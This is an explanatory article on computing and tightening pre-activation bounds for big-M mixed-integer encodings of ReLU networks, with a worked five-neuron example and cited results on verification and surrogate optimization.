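# Computing and tightening pre-activation bounds for mixed-integer encodings of neural networks

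## What are pre-activation bounds, and why does the integer program need them?

A feed-forward neural network is a function built from units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, a. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to a and passes the result to the next layer. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is h = max(0, a), which leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron's pre-activation bounds are two numbers, l and u, such that l ≤ a ≤ u for every network input in the domain considered.

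Once training has set the weights and biases, a neural network is a fixed function, and people may want to prove things about it. For example, they may want to know whether a correctly labeled image can get a different label when each pixel changes by at most some small ε. The allowed changes define a box of images, and any image in the box that gets a different label is an adversarial example. Checking whether one exists is a verification problem, which means determining whether a property holds for every input in a bounded set. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) write it as an optimization problem that maximizes the score of one wrong class minus the score of the right class over all inputs in the box. Any input where this difference is positive is an adversarial example. If the maximum is negative, the right class scores higher than that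 wrong class everywhere in the box.

Searching for adversarial examples cannot prove that none exist, because the search may miss them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compared a search with an exact method on a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong gradient-based attack found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test images. The exact method found them for 4.38% and proved that the remaining images have none.

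A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it also always returns an answer and never rejects a true property. Integer programming is both sound and complete, as long as the network and the property are piecewise linear and the solver has enough time. Faster verifiers often analyze a region larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. They are still sound, but they leave some inputs undecided.

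### Integer programs and branch and bound

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be integers, here 0 or 1, which makes it hard to solve. Letting those variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear program called the LP relaxation. Every solution of the MILP also satisfies the relaxation, so in a maximization problem the relaxation's optimum is at least as high as the MILP's. Branch and bound uses this fact to narrow the search. The solver solves the relaxation, picks a binary variable that came out fractional, and splits the problem into two copies, with the variable set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It discards a copy that has no solution or whose relaxation cannot beat the best MILP solution found so far. According to *Relaxation-Informed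 Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), branching continues until the gap between the best solution and the tightest relaxation falls below a tolerance. With N binary variables the search may run to 2^N subproblems, a risk that Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, give as a reason to keep networks small.

### The big-M encoding

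A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. One binary variable z per neuron is therefore enough to record the side, and four inequalities tie z to the output:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ a − l(1 − z)
- h ≤ u·z

This is the big-M encoding. M traditionally denotes a constant large enough that an inequality has no effect in the cases where it should not apply. Here, l and u serve as those constants.

When z = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ a, which together with h ≥ a gives h = a. Since h ≥ 0, a cannot be negative, so this is the active side of the ReLU. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ u, which should have no effect, and has none if a never exceeds u.

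When z = 0, the unit is inactive. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ a then means that a cannot be positive. The third inequality becomes a ≥ l, which excludes nothing if a never drops below l.

The upper bound u must be high enough not to exclude valid values when the neuron is active, and the lower bound l must be low enough not to exclude them when it is inactive. Both must be finite because they are coefficients of z in the program. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) notes that finite bounds exist when the input domain is bounded, since every pre-activation then stays within some interval. If the inputs were unbounded, a sum such as x1 + x2 could take any value, and no finite u would be valid.

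To encode a whole network, we write these inequalities for every ReLU neuron and add the linear equation that computes each pre-activation from the previous layer's outputs. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, point out that once the input is fixed, every other variable can only take the value the network itself would compute. The exception is z for a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero, where either value works and the output is the same.

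*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) also proves that this encoding has the tightest possible linear relaxation for a single ReLU that receives one number between l and u. The relaxation is no longer the tightest possible when that number is a weighted sum of several inputs, as it nearly always is in a real network.

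Many solvers accept indicator constraints, logical rules of the form "if z = 0 then h ≤ 0", which can be written without explicit bounds. But a solver may convert these rules into big-M inequalities internally, and then it has to find the bounds itself. Fischetti and Jo found that bounds derived automatically by solvers can be rather inaccurate, and they got much better results by computing their own first.

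### The example network

A network with two inputs and five ReLU neurons is small enough to work by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]. The first layer has pre-activations a1 and a2 and outputs h1 and h2. The second has pre-activations p, q and r, and the network's output is y = max(0, p) + max(0, q) + max(0, r). At the input (1, 1) the numbers are:

| Pre-activation | Formula | Value at (1, 1) | Output of the neuron |
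|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | x1 + x2 | 2 | h1 = 2 |
| a2 | x1 − x2 | 0 | h2 = 0 |
| p | h1 + h2 − 3.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| q | h1 + h2 − 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| r | h1 − h2 | 2 | 2 |

So y = 2. (The second neuron happens to show the exception just mentioned: a2 is exactly 0, and its z may be 0 or 1.)

No input gives an output above 2. When a1 and a2 are both positive, h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one of them is positive, h1 + h2 equals that one, which is also at most 2. Hence p is at most −1.5 and q is at most −0.5, so both neurons output zero for every input. Only r remains, and it is at most h1, which is at most 2.

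The encoding has five binary variables, so there are 32 ways to set them. Because p and q never switch on, 24 of these are impossible. But showing that p and q stay off took a short argument specific to this network, and the solver starts without that information.

### Valid bounds and tight bounds

A bound is valid if no input in the domain violates it. Suppose someone mistakenly enters u = 1 for r, whose true maximum is 2. The program then excludes the input (1, 1), where r = 2, because the neuron's output would have to be at least 2 but at most 1 if z = 1, or at most 0 if z = 0. It also excludes every other input that makes r larger than 1. The solver returns a maximum of 1 for y, reached for instance at (1, 0.5). This gives a false proof that y cannot exceed 1.5, and the run looks exactly like a successful one.

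A lower bound can fail in the same way. Setting l = −1 for r excludes the input (1, −1), where r = −2. This mistake doesn't change the maximum of y, but only because y is 0 at that input.

If the bounds for r are instead too wide, say l = −1000 and u = 1000, both cases of the encoding still work and the maximum is still 2. Badilla and colleagues note that the tightness of the bounds doesn't affect correctness, but exceedingly large bounds can hurt the solver's performance. They do so by loosening the relaxation. At r = 0 and z = 0.5, the neuron's true output is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of up to 1 with bounds −2 and 2, and up to 500 with bounds −1000 and 1000. Fang and Serra warn that very large constants also cause numerical problems.

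A bound is tight if it lies close to the smallest or largest value that the pre-activation takes. For r the tightest pair is −2 and 2, because the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) reach those values. Finding the tightest pair requires solving an optimization problem over the part of the network that feeds the neuron, with binary variables of its own. Fang and Serra remark that this eventually takes as much computation as solving the entire model. Users of the encoding therefore settle for bounds between the easiest valid ones and the tightest.

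### Stable and unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues call a neuron stably active if l ≥ 0, in which case h = a for every input in the domain, and stably inactive if u ≤ 0, in which case h = 0. A stable neuron needs no binary variable because the bounds already determine whether h equals a or 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and keeps its binary variable z.

These labels depend on the computed bounds. In the example network, the true range of p is −3.5 to −1.5, so p is inactive for every input. But −3.5 and 0.5 are also valid bounds for p, and someone who has only those must treat the neuron as unstable and give it an unnecessary binary variable. Tighter bounds would not make r stable, because it takes both signs.

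The labels also depend on the input domain. Over the full box, a1 and a2 both range from −2 to 2. If the inputs are restricted to 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, a1 is at least 0.5 and a2 is at least 0.1, so both neurons are stably active. Verification questions usually concern small boxes around one input, which makes them easier to answer because more neurons are likely to be stable.

### From verifying networks to optimizing over them

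The encoding was developed over a few months in 2017. In May, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used it to compute how much total input disturbance a classifier tolerates. They gave each neuron a single constant M that bounds its pre-activation on both sides, and derived it by interval arithmetic, which computes a neuron's bounds using only those of the previous layer. They also outlined much of the later subject, observing that a large M weakens the relaxation and that a neuron needs no binary variable if its bounds determine the sign of its pre-activation.

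In June 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti turned the question of whether a network can ever produce a given output into a problem for a standard solver (*An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*). According to Tjeng and colleagues, Lomuscio and Maganti also used one symmetric constant, which amounts to widening the tighter bound until it matches the looser one in magnitude. For example, the bounds −3.5 and 0.5 for p would become −3.5 and 3.5.

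Fischetti and Jo followed in December with separate constants for the two sides. Their networks were tiny, the smallest having three hidden layers of eight neurons, but they could find provably near-minimal changes that fool a digit classifier, often to just two or three pixels. They acknowledged that another group had independently proposed a similar model to count a network's linear pieces. Tjeng and colleagues kept the separate bounds, as in the four inequalities above, and applied the method to a network with 107,496 ReLUs. The solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the samples.

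The same inequalities used to verify a network also work when the network stands in for something else, such as a physical process with no usable formula. One trains a network on data from the process, embeds it in a larger MILP as a surrogate, and lets the solver choose its inputs. In 2019, Grimstad and Andersson's *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* applied this method to planning oil production, with ten networks modelling the flow of mixed fluids through pipes. Tightening the bounds let the solver quickly reach optimality on a problem for which it had otherwise found no feasible solution.

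The encoding represents the network exactly, but the network is only a surrogate for a real process, and tighter bounds don't make it more accurate. A solver that maximizes the surrogate tends to find points where it overestimates the true value, and Huchette and colleagues caution that the network's best point may be a poor choice in reality.

People have used surrogates anyway. Fang and Serra list many applications, including wind farm planning and underground hydrogen storage, and packages such as OMLT and Gurobi Machine Learning now write the constraints automatically. Researchers have proposed stronger formulations since 2017, but *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) still describes the big-M encoding as the most widely used in the literature.

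## How do loose bounds slow the solver?

The solver uses the LP relaxation to decide which parts of the search it can skip, and loose bounds enlarge that relaxation. For a single neuron the relaxation is a triangle whose size depends only on l and u.

### The triangle

Take an unstable neuron, so that l is negative and u is positive, and let z take any value between 0 and 1. The two inequalities that contain z then limit it from both sides:

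- h ≤ u·z gives z ≥ h/u
- h ≤ a − l(1 − z) gives z ≤ 1 − (h − a)/(−l)

The relaxation contains a pair (a, h) with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a whenever some z fits between these limits, which requires h/u ≤ 1 − (h − a)/(−l). Multiplying both sides by −lu and collecting the terms in h removes z altogether:

h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

This is a straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU follows the two lower sides, so the neuron cannot produce any point above them. Grimstad and Andersson point out that the relaxed neuron can have a positive output even when a is negative. They also note that the upper edge depends on both bounds, so raising l or lowering u brings it down.

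The triangle's base has length −l and its height is u, so its area is −lu/2. The output error is largest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper edge allows outputs up to −lu/(u − l). Doubling both bounds doubles this maximum error and quadruples the area.

### Separate bounds or one constant

The error at a = 0 is always smaller than both −l and u, and at least half the smaller of the two. It is therefore small whenever either bound is close to zero. With l = −0.1 and u = 10, for example, the error is 1/10.1, or about 0.1.

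The early verifiers that used a single constant M = max(−l, u) lost this advantage. For the same neuron, M is 10, the bounds become −10 and 10, and the false output at zero rises to M/2 = 5, about fifty times as much. The encoding no longer reflects that the neuron is almost stably active. A method that computes M from l and u already has both numbers, so keeping them separate needs no extra bound computation. The two encodings are the same only when −l = u, as for r in the example network.

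### From a loose triangle to a larger search

The solver first solves the relaxation of the whole program, which gives the root bound. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) defines the tightness of a formulation as the gap between this bound and the true optimum.

In the example network the true maximum of y is 2. Suppose three methods have produced the following bounds for p and q, with r in [−2, 2] each time. (Later sections explain how to compute them.)

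| Bounding method | p | q | Root bound on y | Nodes searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−2.5, 1.5] | 3 | 5 |
| Linear programs | [−3.5, −0.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | 7/3 | 3 |
| Exact | [−3.5, −1.5] | [−2.5, −0.5] | 2 | 1 |

The root bounds follow from the formula for the upper edge. With interval bounds:

- the output of p is at most 0.5(p + 3.5)/4 = (h1 + h2)/8
- the output of q is at most 1.5(q + 2.5)/4 = 3(h1 + h2)/8
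- the output of r is at most 2(r + 2)/4 = (h1 − h2)/2 + 1

These add up to h1 + 1, and h1 is at most 2, so the root bound is 3. The relaxation reaches it at the input (1, 1), with outputs of 0.25, 0.75 and 2. Together, p and q add 1 to the bound even though no real input activates either of them.

With the bounds from linear programs, p is stably inactive and contributes nothing to the sum. The edge for q drops to (h1 + h2)/6, the sum becomes 2h1/3 − h2/3 + 1, and its maximum is 7/3. With exact bounds, only r remains, and the root bound equals the true maximum.

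Symmetric constants loosen the relaxation further. If the bounds for p become −3.5 and 3.5 and those for q become −2.5 and 2.5, each of the two neurons may output up to (h1 + h2)/2, and the root bound rises from 3 to 4.5.

The last column of the table counts nodes, the subproblems that branch and bound has to examine. Suppose the solver has already found the input (1, 1), where y = 2. It can discard a node only if y cannot exceed 2 in the node's relaxation.

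With exact bounds, the root meets this condition and the search ends there. With the bounds from linear programs, 7/3 is too high, so the solver branches on the binary variable of q. Setting it to 0 removes q's contribution and leaves a sum of at most 2. Setting it to 1 forces the output of q to equal q, and the sum becomes 3h1/2 + h2/2 − 1.5. In the relaxation, h1 is at most 2 and h1 + h2 is at most 3, so this sum is also at most 2. The solver discards both branches and finishes after three nodes.

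With interval bounds the solver has to deal with p as well. Setting the binary variable of p to 1 requires h1 + h2 ≥ 3.5, which even the relaxation rules out. Setting it to 0 leaves a bound of 2.75, and the solver must then split on q as before, for a total of five nodes. Branching on q first would take seven. (A commercial solver would probably settle a problem this small before branching, because it simplifies the program and adds further inequalities first.)

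In a larger network, fixing one binary variable makes that neuron exact but leaves the other neurons' triangle relaxations unchanged unless the solver also tightens their bounds. If those relaxations keep the objective bound too high, the solver has to split again, and each level of splitting can double the number of nodes.

### How the error reaches later layers

The relaxation can allow outputs that a layer cannot produce, and these become inputs to the next layer. In the example network, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, but the relaxation lets it reach 3 at (1, 1), where a2 = 0 but the second neuron's triangle allows h2 = 1. A linear program that maximizes q therefore returns 0.5 instead of −0.5, so q appears unstable although it is always off.

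Suppose the first layer had bounds of −4 and 4 instead of −2 and 2. Its upper edges would be (a1 + 4)/2 and (a2 + 4)/2, which add up to x1 + 4, so the relaxation would let h1 + h2 reach 5. The linear program's upper bound on p would rise from −0.5 to 1.5, making p unstable. The mixed-integer program would then have another binary variable, and another triangle relaxation would loosen the root bound. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) describes the same build-up for interval arithmetic, where weak bounds passed from layer to layer produce a much weaker model.

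### Tight for one neuron, loose for the layer before

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u, so no encoding can be tighter in terms of a and h. But a tighter one is possible in terms of the previous layer's outputs, because a is a weighted sum of those outputs and very different outputs can give the same a.

In the example network, a2 = x1 − x2 is 0 at both the center of the input box, (0, 0), and the corner (1, 1). The triangle allows h2 = 1 at both points.

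No convex relaxation can do better at the center. The point (0, 0) lies halfway between (1, −1), where h2 = 2, and (−1, 1), where h2 = 0, so any convex region that contains those two points also contains h2 = 1 at the center. The corner does not lie between other points of the box, so the tightest relaxation in terms of x1 and x2 allows only the true output there, 0. The big-M encoding still allows 1 because it depends only on the value of a2, not on which input produced it.

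This gap can be arbitrarily large. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ. At a corner where the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, the sum and the true output are both 0, but the encoding allows an output of γn/2. The second neuron of the example network behaves the same way, with n = 2 and γ = 1. Tighter bounds cannot reduce its gap, since its bounds of −2 and 2 are already exact.

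What does help is to add inequalities that involve the previous layer's outputs. In the example network, interval arithmetic shows that h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. For all such values:

- the output of p is at most h2/4
- the output of q is at most 3h2/4
- the output of r is at most 2 − h2

Adding the three lines gives y ≤ 2. This lowers the root bound from 3 to the true maximum, even though p and q still have their loose interval bounds.

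The number of inequalities needed for the tightest relaxation of a neuron grows exponentially with its number of inputs. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls the full set impractical for this reason. Anderson and colleagues avoid writing them all down by solving the relaxation, looking for an inequality that its solution violates, and adding that one as a cut. The search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

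Anderson and colleagues report that, on 100 verification problems for a digit classifier, these cuts reduced the average time from 1,233 seconds with the ordinary big-M encoding to 174 seconds. With no cuts at all, the average was 1,800 seconds and the remaining gap was 126%. For larger networks they measured only the bound at the root, which a few rounds of their cuts improved by about 15%. The solver's own methods improved it by roughly 18% but took almost a hundred times as long.

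*Partition-based formulations* offers a compromise by dividing each neuron's inputs into groups. A single group gives the big-M encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation. These formulations still need valid bounds, so they do not replace bound tightening.

### What the measurements show

Wang, Lozano and colleagues (2021) tested the root bound most directly, in *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks*. For 36 single networks with two or four hidden layers of 50 neurons, they computed pre-activation bounds with linear programs and again with integer programs limited to five seconds each. They then gave both sets to the same solver and recorded the root bound.

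The integer programs improved the root bound by 78% on average over the one obtained with linear programs, and by 68% to 99% depending on the problem. These percentages do not measure how much of the gap to the true optimum closed. Computing the tighter bounds took 306 seconds on average, compared with 6 seconds for the linear programs.

Wang and colleagues also added the cuts of Anderson and colleagues. With bounds from linear programs, the cuts improved the root bound by 43%. With bounds from integer programs, they only raised the improvement from 78% to 87%. In this test, tightening the pre-activation bounds helped more than adding the cuts, and it reduced the benefit of adding them.

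A better root bound should reduce the number of nodes and the solve time, and most of the evidence supports this. In one comparison by Tjeng and colleagues, the average number of nodes rose from about 2 to 650 when they computed bounds over all valid images instead of the small box around one image.

Grimstad and Andersson measured bound widths and solve times for networks that approximate quadratic functions. For functions of four variables, tightening the bounds with linear programs reduced the average width from 14.8 to 6.5 and the solve time from 3.5 to 1.4 seconds, excluding the time spent on bounding. The share of neurons proved always off stayed at 4.9%. This suggests that most of the gain came from smaller triangles rather than fewer binary variables, although the 4.9% leaves out neurons proved always on.

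Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, ran a much larger comparison with 1,080 networks trained on three test functions of two variables. Two thirds of the networks used a ReLU with capped output. Bounds from linear programs were on average 54% as wide as interval bounds, and the solver took 57% as long with them. The share of stable neurons rose by 5.5 percentage points.

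The time ratio covers only problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds. Halving the widths made these problems faster to solve but barely changed how many the solver finished within the five-minute limit, which was 912 with the tighter bounds and 911 with the interval bounds.

The same study shows that bound width can be a misleading measure of how much loose bounds slow the solver. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose the scaling factors to make the weights small. Interval bounds shrank to 0.39 times their former width, but solve time fell only to 0.94 times what it had been, and no additional neurons became stable.

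Scaling down a layer's weights shrinks the triangle relaxation of each ReLU, but the next layer's correspondingly larger weights multiply the relaxation error back to its old size, so the relaxation is as loose as before. Bound widths can therefore be compared only between methods applied to the same weights.

Calvin Tsay's *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* has the most recent figures, and reports the relaxation gap, the number of unstable neurons, the number of nodes and the solve time together. Tsay trained networks with penalties that favor narrow bounds, a small relaxation gap, or both. The table gives averages for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained to imitate a standard two-variable test function, with the weakest penalty Tsay tried.

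| Penalty during training | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Relaxation gap | Nodes | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 350.81 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 |
| Bound width | 79 | 0.24 | 1,280 | 1.73 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 0.01 | 693,029 | 582 |
| Both | 77 | 0.00 | 204 | 0.60 |

Each row describes different networks, and a penalty can also make the learned function simpler and so easier to optimize, so the table does not isolate the effect of the bounds as Wang and colleagues' test does. Even so, the third row shows that a small relaxation gap does not guarantee a short search. Those networks had almost no gap, but the solver still examined nearly 700,000 nodes. Tsay attributes this to the binary variables. The penalty on the gap had stabilized none of the neurons, so the solver still had 125 of them to branch on.

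## How does fixing stable neurons shrink the integer program?

Tight bounds shrink the relaxation of every neuron that keeps its binary variable. If a neuron's bounds show that its pre-activation never changes sign, most of its encoding becomes unnecessary.

### What the bounds let us delete

Each unstable neuron adds a binary variable z, an output variable h, four inequalities and an equation for a. A stably inactive neuron always outputs 0, so we can remove all of these, along with the neuron's column in the next layer's weight matrix, which holds the weights that multiply h.

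If a neuron is stably active, we can replace its binary variable and four inequalities with the linear equation h = a. Since a is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, we can also substitute that sum wherever h appears in the next layer. This leaves fewer variables, but the next layer's equations may be denser because they depend directly on outputs from two layers back.

Modelers often fix z at 1 instead of making the substitution. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* because packages such as OMLT expect all neurons in a layer to have the same activation function.

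When every neuron in a layer is stable, the whole layer is linear and merges with the next one. Suppose all its neurons are active, with weight matrix W1 and biases b1, and the next layer has W2 and b2. For an input x to the first of these layers, the pre-activations of the next are

W2(W1·x + b1) + b2 = (W2·W1)x + (W2·b1 + b2)

We can therefore merge the two layers into one with a single matrix multiplication. If some of the stable neurons are inactive, we first set their rows of W1 and their entries of b1 to zero.

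Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used such rules to make networks small enough for devices with little memory. Their algorithm uses integer programs to find the stable neurons, then removes units and layers without changing the output. This guarantee holds only over the chosen input domain. Kumar and Serra (2019), in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that more units can be removed and more layers collapsed when the domain is smaller.

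The example network collapses completely on the small box 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4. Both first-layer neurons are active there, so h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. Substituting gives:

- p = 2·x1 − 3.5, which lies between −2.5 and −1.5
- q = 2·x1 − 2.5, which lies between −1.5 and −0.5
- r = 2·x2, which lies between 0 and 0.8

All five neurons are stable, so y equals 2·x2 and finding its maximum of 0.8 needs no search. Merging also tightened the lower bound on r. Interval arithmetic on the unmerged network uses only 0.5 ≤ h1 ≤ 1.4 and 0.1 ≤ h2 ≤ 1, so it bounds r between −0.5 and 1.3, and r looks unstable. After the substitution, x1 cancels, which shows that r is never negative.

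### Counting binaries and activation patterns

Over the full box, we cannot merge the first layer because a1 and a2 each take both positive and negative values. The number of binary variables depends on how tightly we bound p and q.

| Bounds | Stable neurons | Binary variables | On/off patterns at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | none | 5 | 32 |
| Linear programs | p | 4 | 16 |
| Exact | p and q | 3 | 8 |

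With exact bounds, the second layer reduces to y = max(0, h1 − h2), and the program has 12 ReLU inequalities instead of 20. No bounding method can reduce the number of binary variables below three on this box.

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. A stable neuron has one possible state and an unstable neuron has two, so k unstable neurons allow at most 2^k patterns. Each binary variable we remove halves this limit.

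The number of patterns that inputs can produce is usually much smaller, because the neurons' states depend on one another. For example, if a1 is positive and a2 is negative, then h2 is 0 and r equals h1, so r must be positive. The three neurons that switch divide the input box into five regions instead of eight, and the network is linear on each.

Larger networks with few inputs have far fewer regions than the limit allows. Plate and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons on a standard test function called peaks. These networks had 6,717 regions on average, while the limit of 2^125 is about 4 × 10^37. A sharper limit uses the fact that 25 lines cut a plane into at most 326 pieces. If every layer cuts every existing piece into 326, there are 326^5 regions, or about 4 × 10^12.

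Branch and bound doesn't have to visit every region, since one relaxation can rule out many at once. But the solver has no list of the possible activation patterns, so it may explore many nodes for combinations that no input produces. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay's unpenalized networks of the same shape, trained on the peaks function over a smaller domain, were still unsolved after more than 2.3 million nodes, though they probably had far fewer regions than that.

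The number of regions does not predict the solve time either. When Plate and colleagues added a small L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the average number of regions rose from 6,717 to 8,560, but the solve time fell from 147 seconds to 10.

### Neurons that only look unstable

Some unstable neurons really switch between on and off. Better bounds can stabilize only the others, such as p and q with interval bounds.

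One input that turns a neuron on and one that turns it off are enough to prove that it switches. In the example network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) prove this for a1, a2 and r, because each neuron's pre-activation has opposite signs at the two inputs. Proving that p is always off requires a bound that holds for the whole domain, which no number of test inputs can provide.

*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) uses this asymmetry in an algorithm. Its integer program finds an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state not yet observed. The first input shows one state of every neuron. Each later solve either shows the other state of at least one neuron or proves that no unobserved state is reachable. A network with N neurons therefore needs at most N + 1 solves, whereas minimizing and maximizing every pre-activation takes 2N. The algorithm only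 identifies the stable neurons, so the big-M encoding still needs numerical bounds for the rest.

### Unstable neurons in verified networks

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds with interval arithmetic and linear programs, then reported how many neurons remained unstable. The table gives averages per test image. The first three networks classify handwritten digits, and the last classifies color photographs.

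| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Wrong labels ruled out by bounds (of 9) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained with a certified bound on the loss | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different certified bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| Residual, trained with a certified bound on the loss | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 |

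The first two networks have the same shape, but one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The smallest network was the slowest of the four. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that running time correlates much better with the number of unstable neurons than with the total number of neurons.

This is a correlation across networks trained in different ways. The bounds also ruled out twice as many wrong labels for the first network as for the second, which makes the remaining problem easier regardless of the number of binary variables. The reported times include bounding, which accounts for 3.44 of the 3.5 seconds for the first network. The residual network has a low share of unstable neurons but is a poor classifier, misclassifying 73% of its unperturbed test images.

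Even with 546 binary variables, the solver rarely needed a large search. For the adversarially trained network, the median image needed no branching, one image in ten needed more than about 200 nodes, and the largest search within the 20-minute limit had 50,360 nodes.

### What decides the count

Suppose each input to a first-layer neuron may move by up to ε from a central point. If c is the pre-activation at that point and S is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights, the pre-activation ranges from c − εS to c + εS. The neuron is therefore stable exactly when |c| ≥ εS. This condition is easier to satisfy when the domain is smaller, the incoming weights are smaller, or c is farther from zero.

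Stable neurons are harder to find in surrogate models, because the optimizer may choose any input in the domain. All 125 neurons in Tsay's unpenalized five-layer networks were unstable under interval bounds, compared with 2.5% of the neurons in Tjeng and colleagues' first network.

Tjeng and colleagues also varied ε for a fixed network. In their first network, which was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply once ε exceeded 0.102. Training had made the neurons stable over almost exactly the intended range. Two other networks showed no such jump.

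Depth makes neurons harder to fix mainly because interval bounds tend to widen from layer to layer, and a very wide interval almost always contains zero. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastrucci and colleagues measured an average interval width of around 10^10 for networks with 20 hidden layers of 102 neurons. Many neurons in such a network may never switch, but interval arithmetic is unlikely to prove it. Depth does not always prevent fixing, since fewer than 2% of the residual network's neurons were unstable on small boxes.

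### Training for stability

Anyone who controls the training can aim for stable neurons directly, or indirectly through L1 penalties, which drive many weights to zero. Kumar and Serra found that both L1 penalties and adversarial training increased the number of stable neurons in digit classifiers.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't always leave fewer unstable neurons. In Tsay's five-layer networks for one test function, increasing the strength from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the number of unstable neurons from 105 to 85, but at 0.01 all 125 were unstable. A likely reason is that Tsay's penalty shrinks the biases along with the weights. If both shrink in proportion, a first-layer neuron gets no closer to being stable.

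Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalized instability directly. During training, they computed each neuron's lower and upper bounds, l and u, and added −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss. This penalty is larger when the bounds have opposite signs, because l·u is then negative, than when they have the same sign. Making the weights sparse had already made some previously intractable verification problems tractable, and the stability penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

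Tsay uses a more direct penalty, the smaller of −l and u, which is the distance one bound must move to make the neuron stable. With interval bounds, this is 0.5 for p and 1.5 for q in the example network, and the penalty has the same slope at both. The tanh penalty flattens when l·u is far below −1, and its slope with respect to l·u is about 37 times smaller at q than at p. It therefore barely pushes neurons with wide bounds toward stability. This may explain why the tanh penalty helped in verification, where the boxes are small, but did almost nothing over the large domains of Tsay's surrogates.

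By contrast, Tsay's relaxation-gap penalty is based on the difference between the network's true output for a training input and the lowest output the relaxation allows. To find that lowest output, Tsay solves the linear program with the input fixed and the binaries relaxed. The linear program's dual values supply the gradient. Tsay treats l and u as constants in this step, so the penalty does not directly push any neuron toward stability. Combining it with a penalty on bound width adds that push.

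The next table compares these penalties for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained on the two-variable Ackley function, which has many local minima. The test errors are averages over three test functions.

| Penalty | Strength | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Solve time (s) | Test error relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 125 | over 1,800 | 1 |
| tanh penalty | 0.01 | 120 | over 1,800 | 0.95 |
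| Distance to stability | 0.0001 | 101 | 492 | 0.80 |
| Distance to stability | 0.001 | 83 | 36 | 1.34 |
| Distance to stability | 0.01 | 35 | 0.11 | 6.47 |
| Bound width | 0.0001 | 99 | 470 | 0.78 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 0.0001 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 0.01 | 11 | 0.01 | 42.91 |

A weak penalty reduced the test error here. Strong penalties made the program trivial to solve but made the network a poor model of the function. Training took roughly two to three times as long with the distance penalty and five to ten times as long with the combined one.

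The number of binaries alone does not determine the solve time either. The two rows with 99 and 100 unstable neurons differ in solve time by a factor of almost 190. Their relaxation gaps were 8.54 and practically zero.

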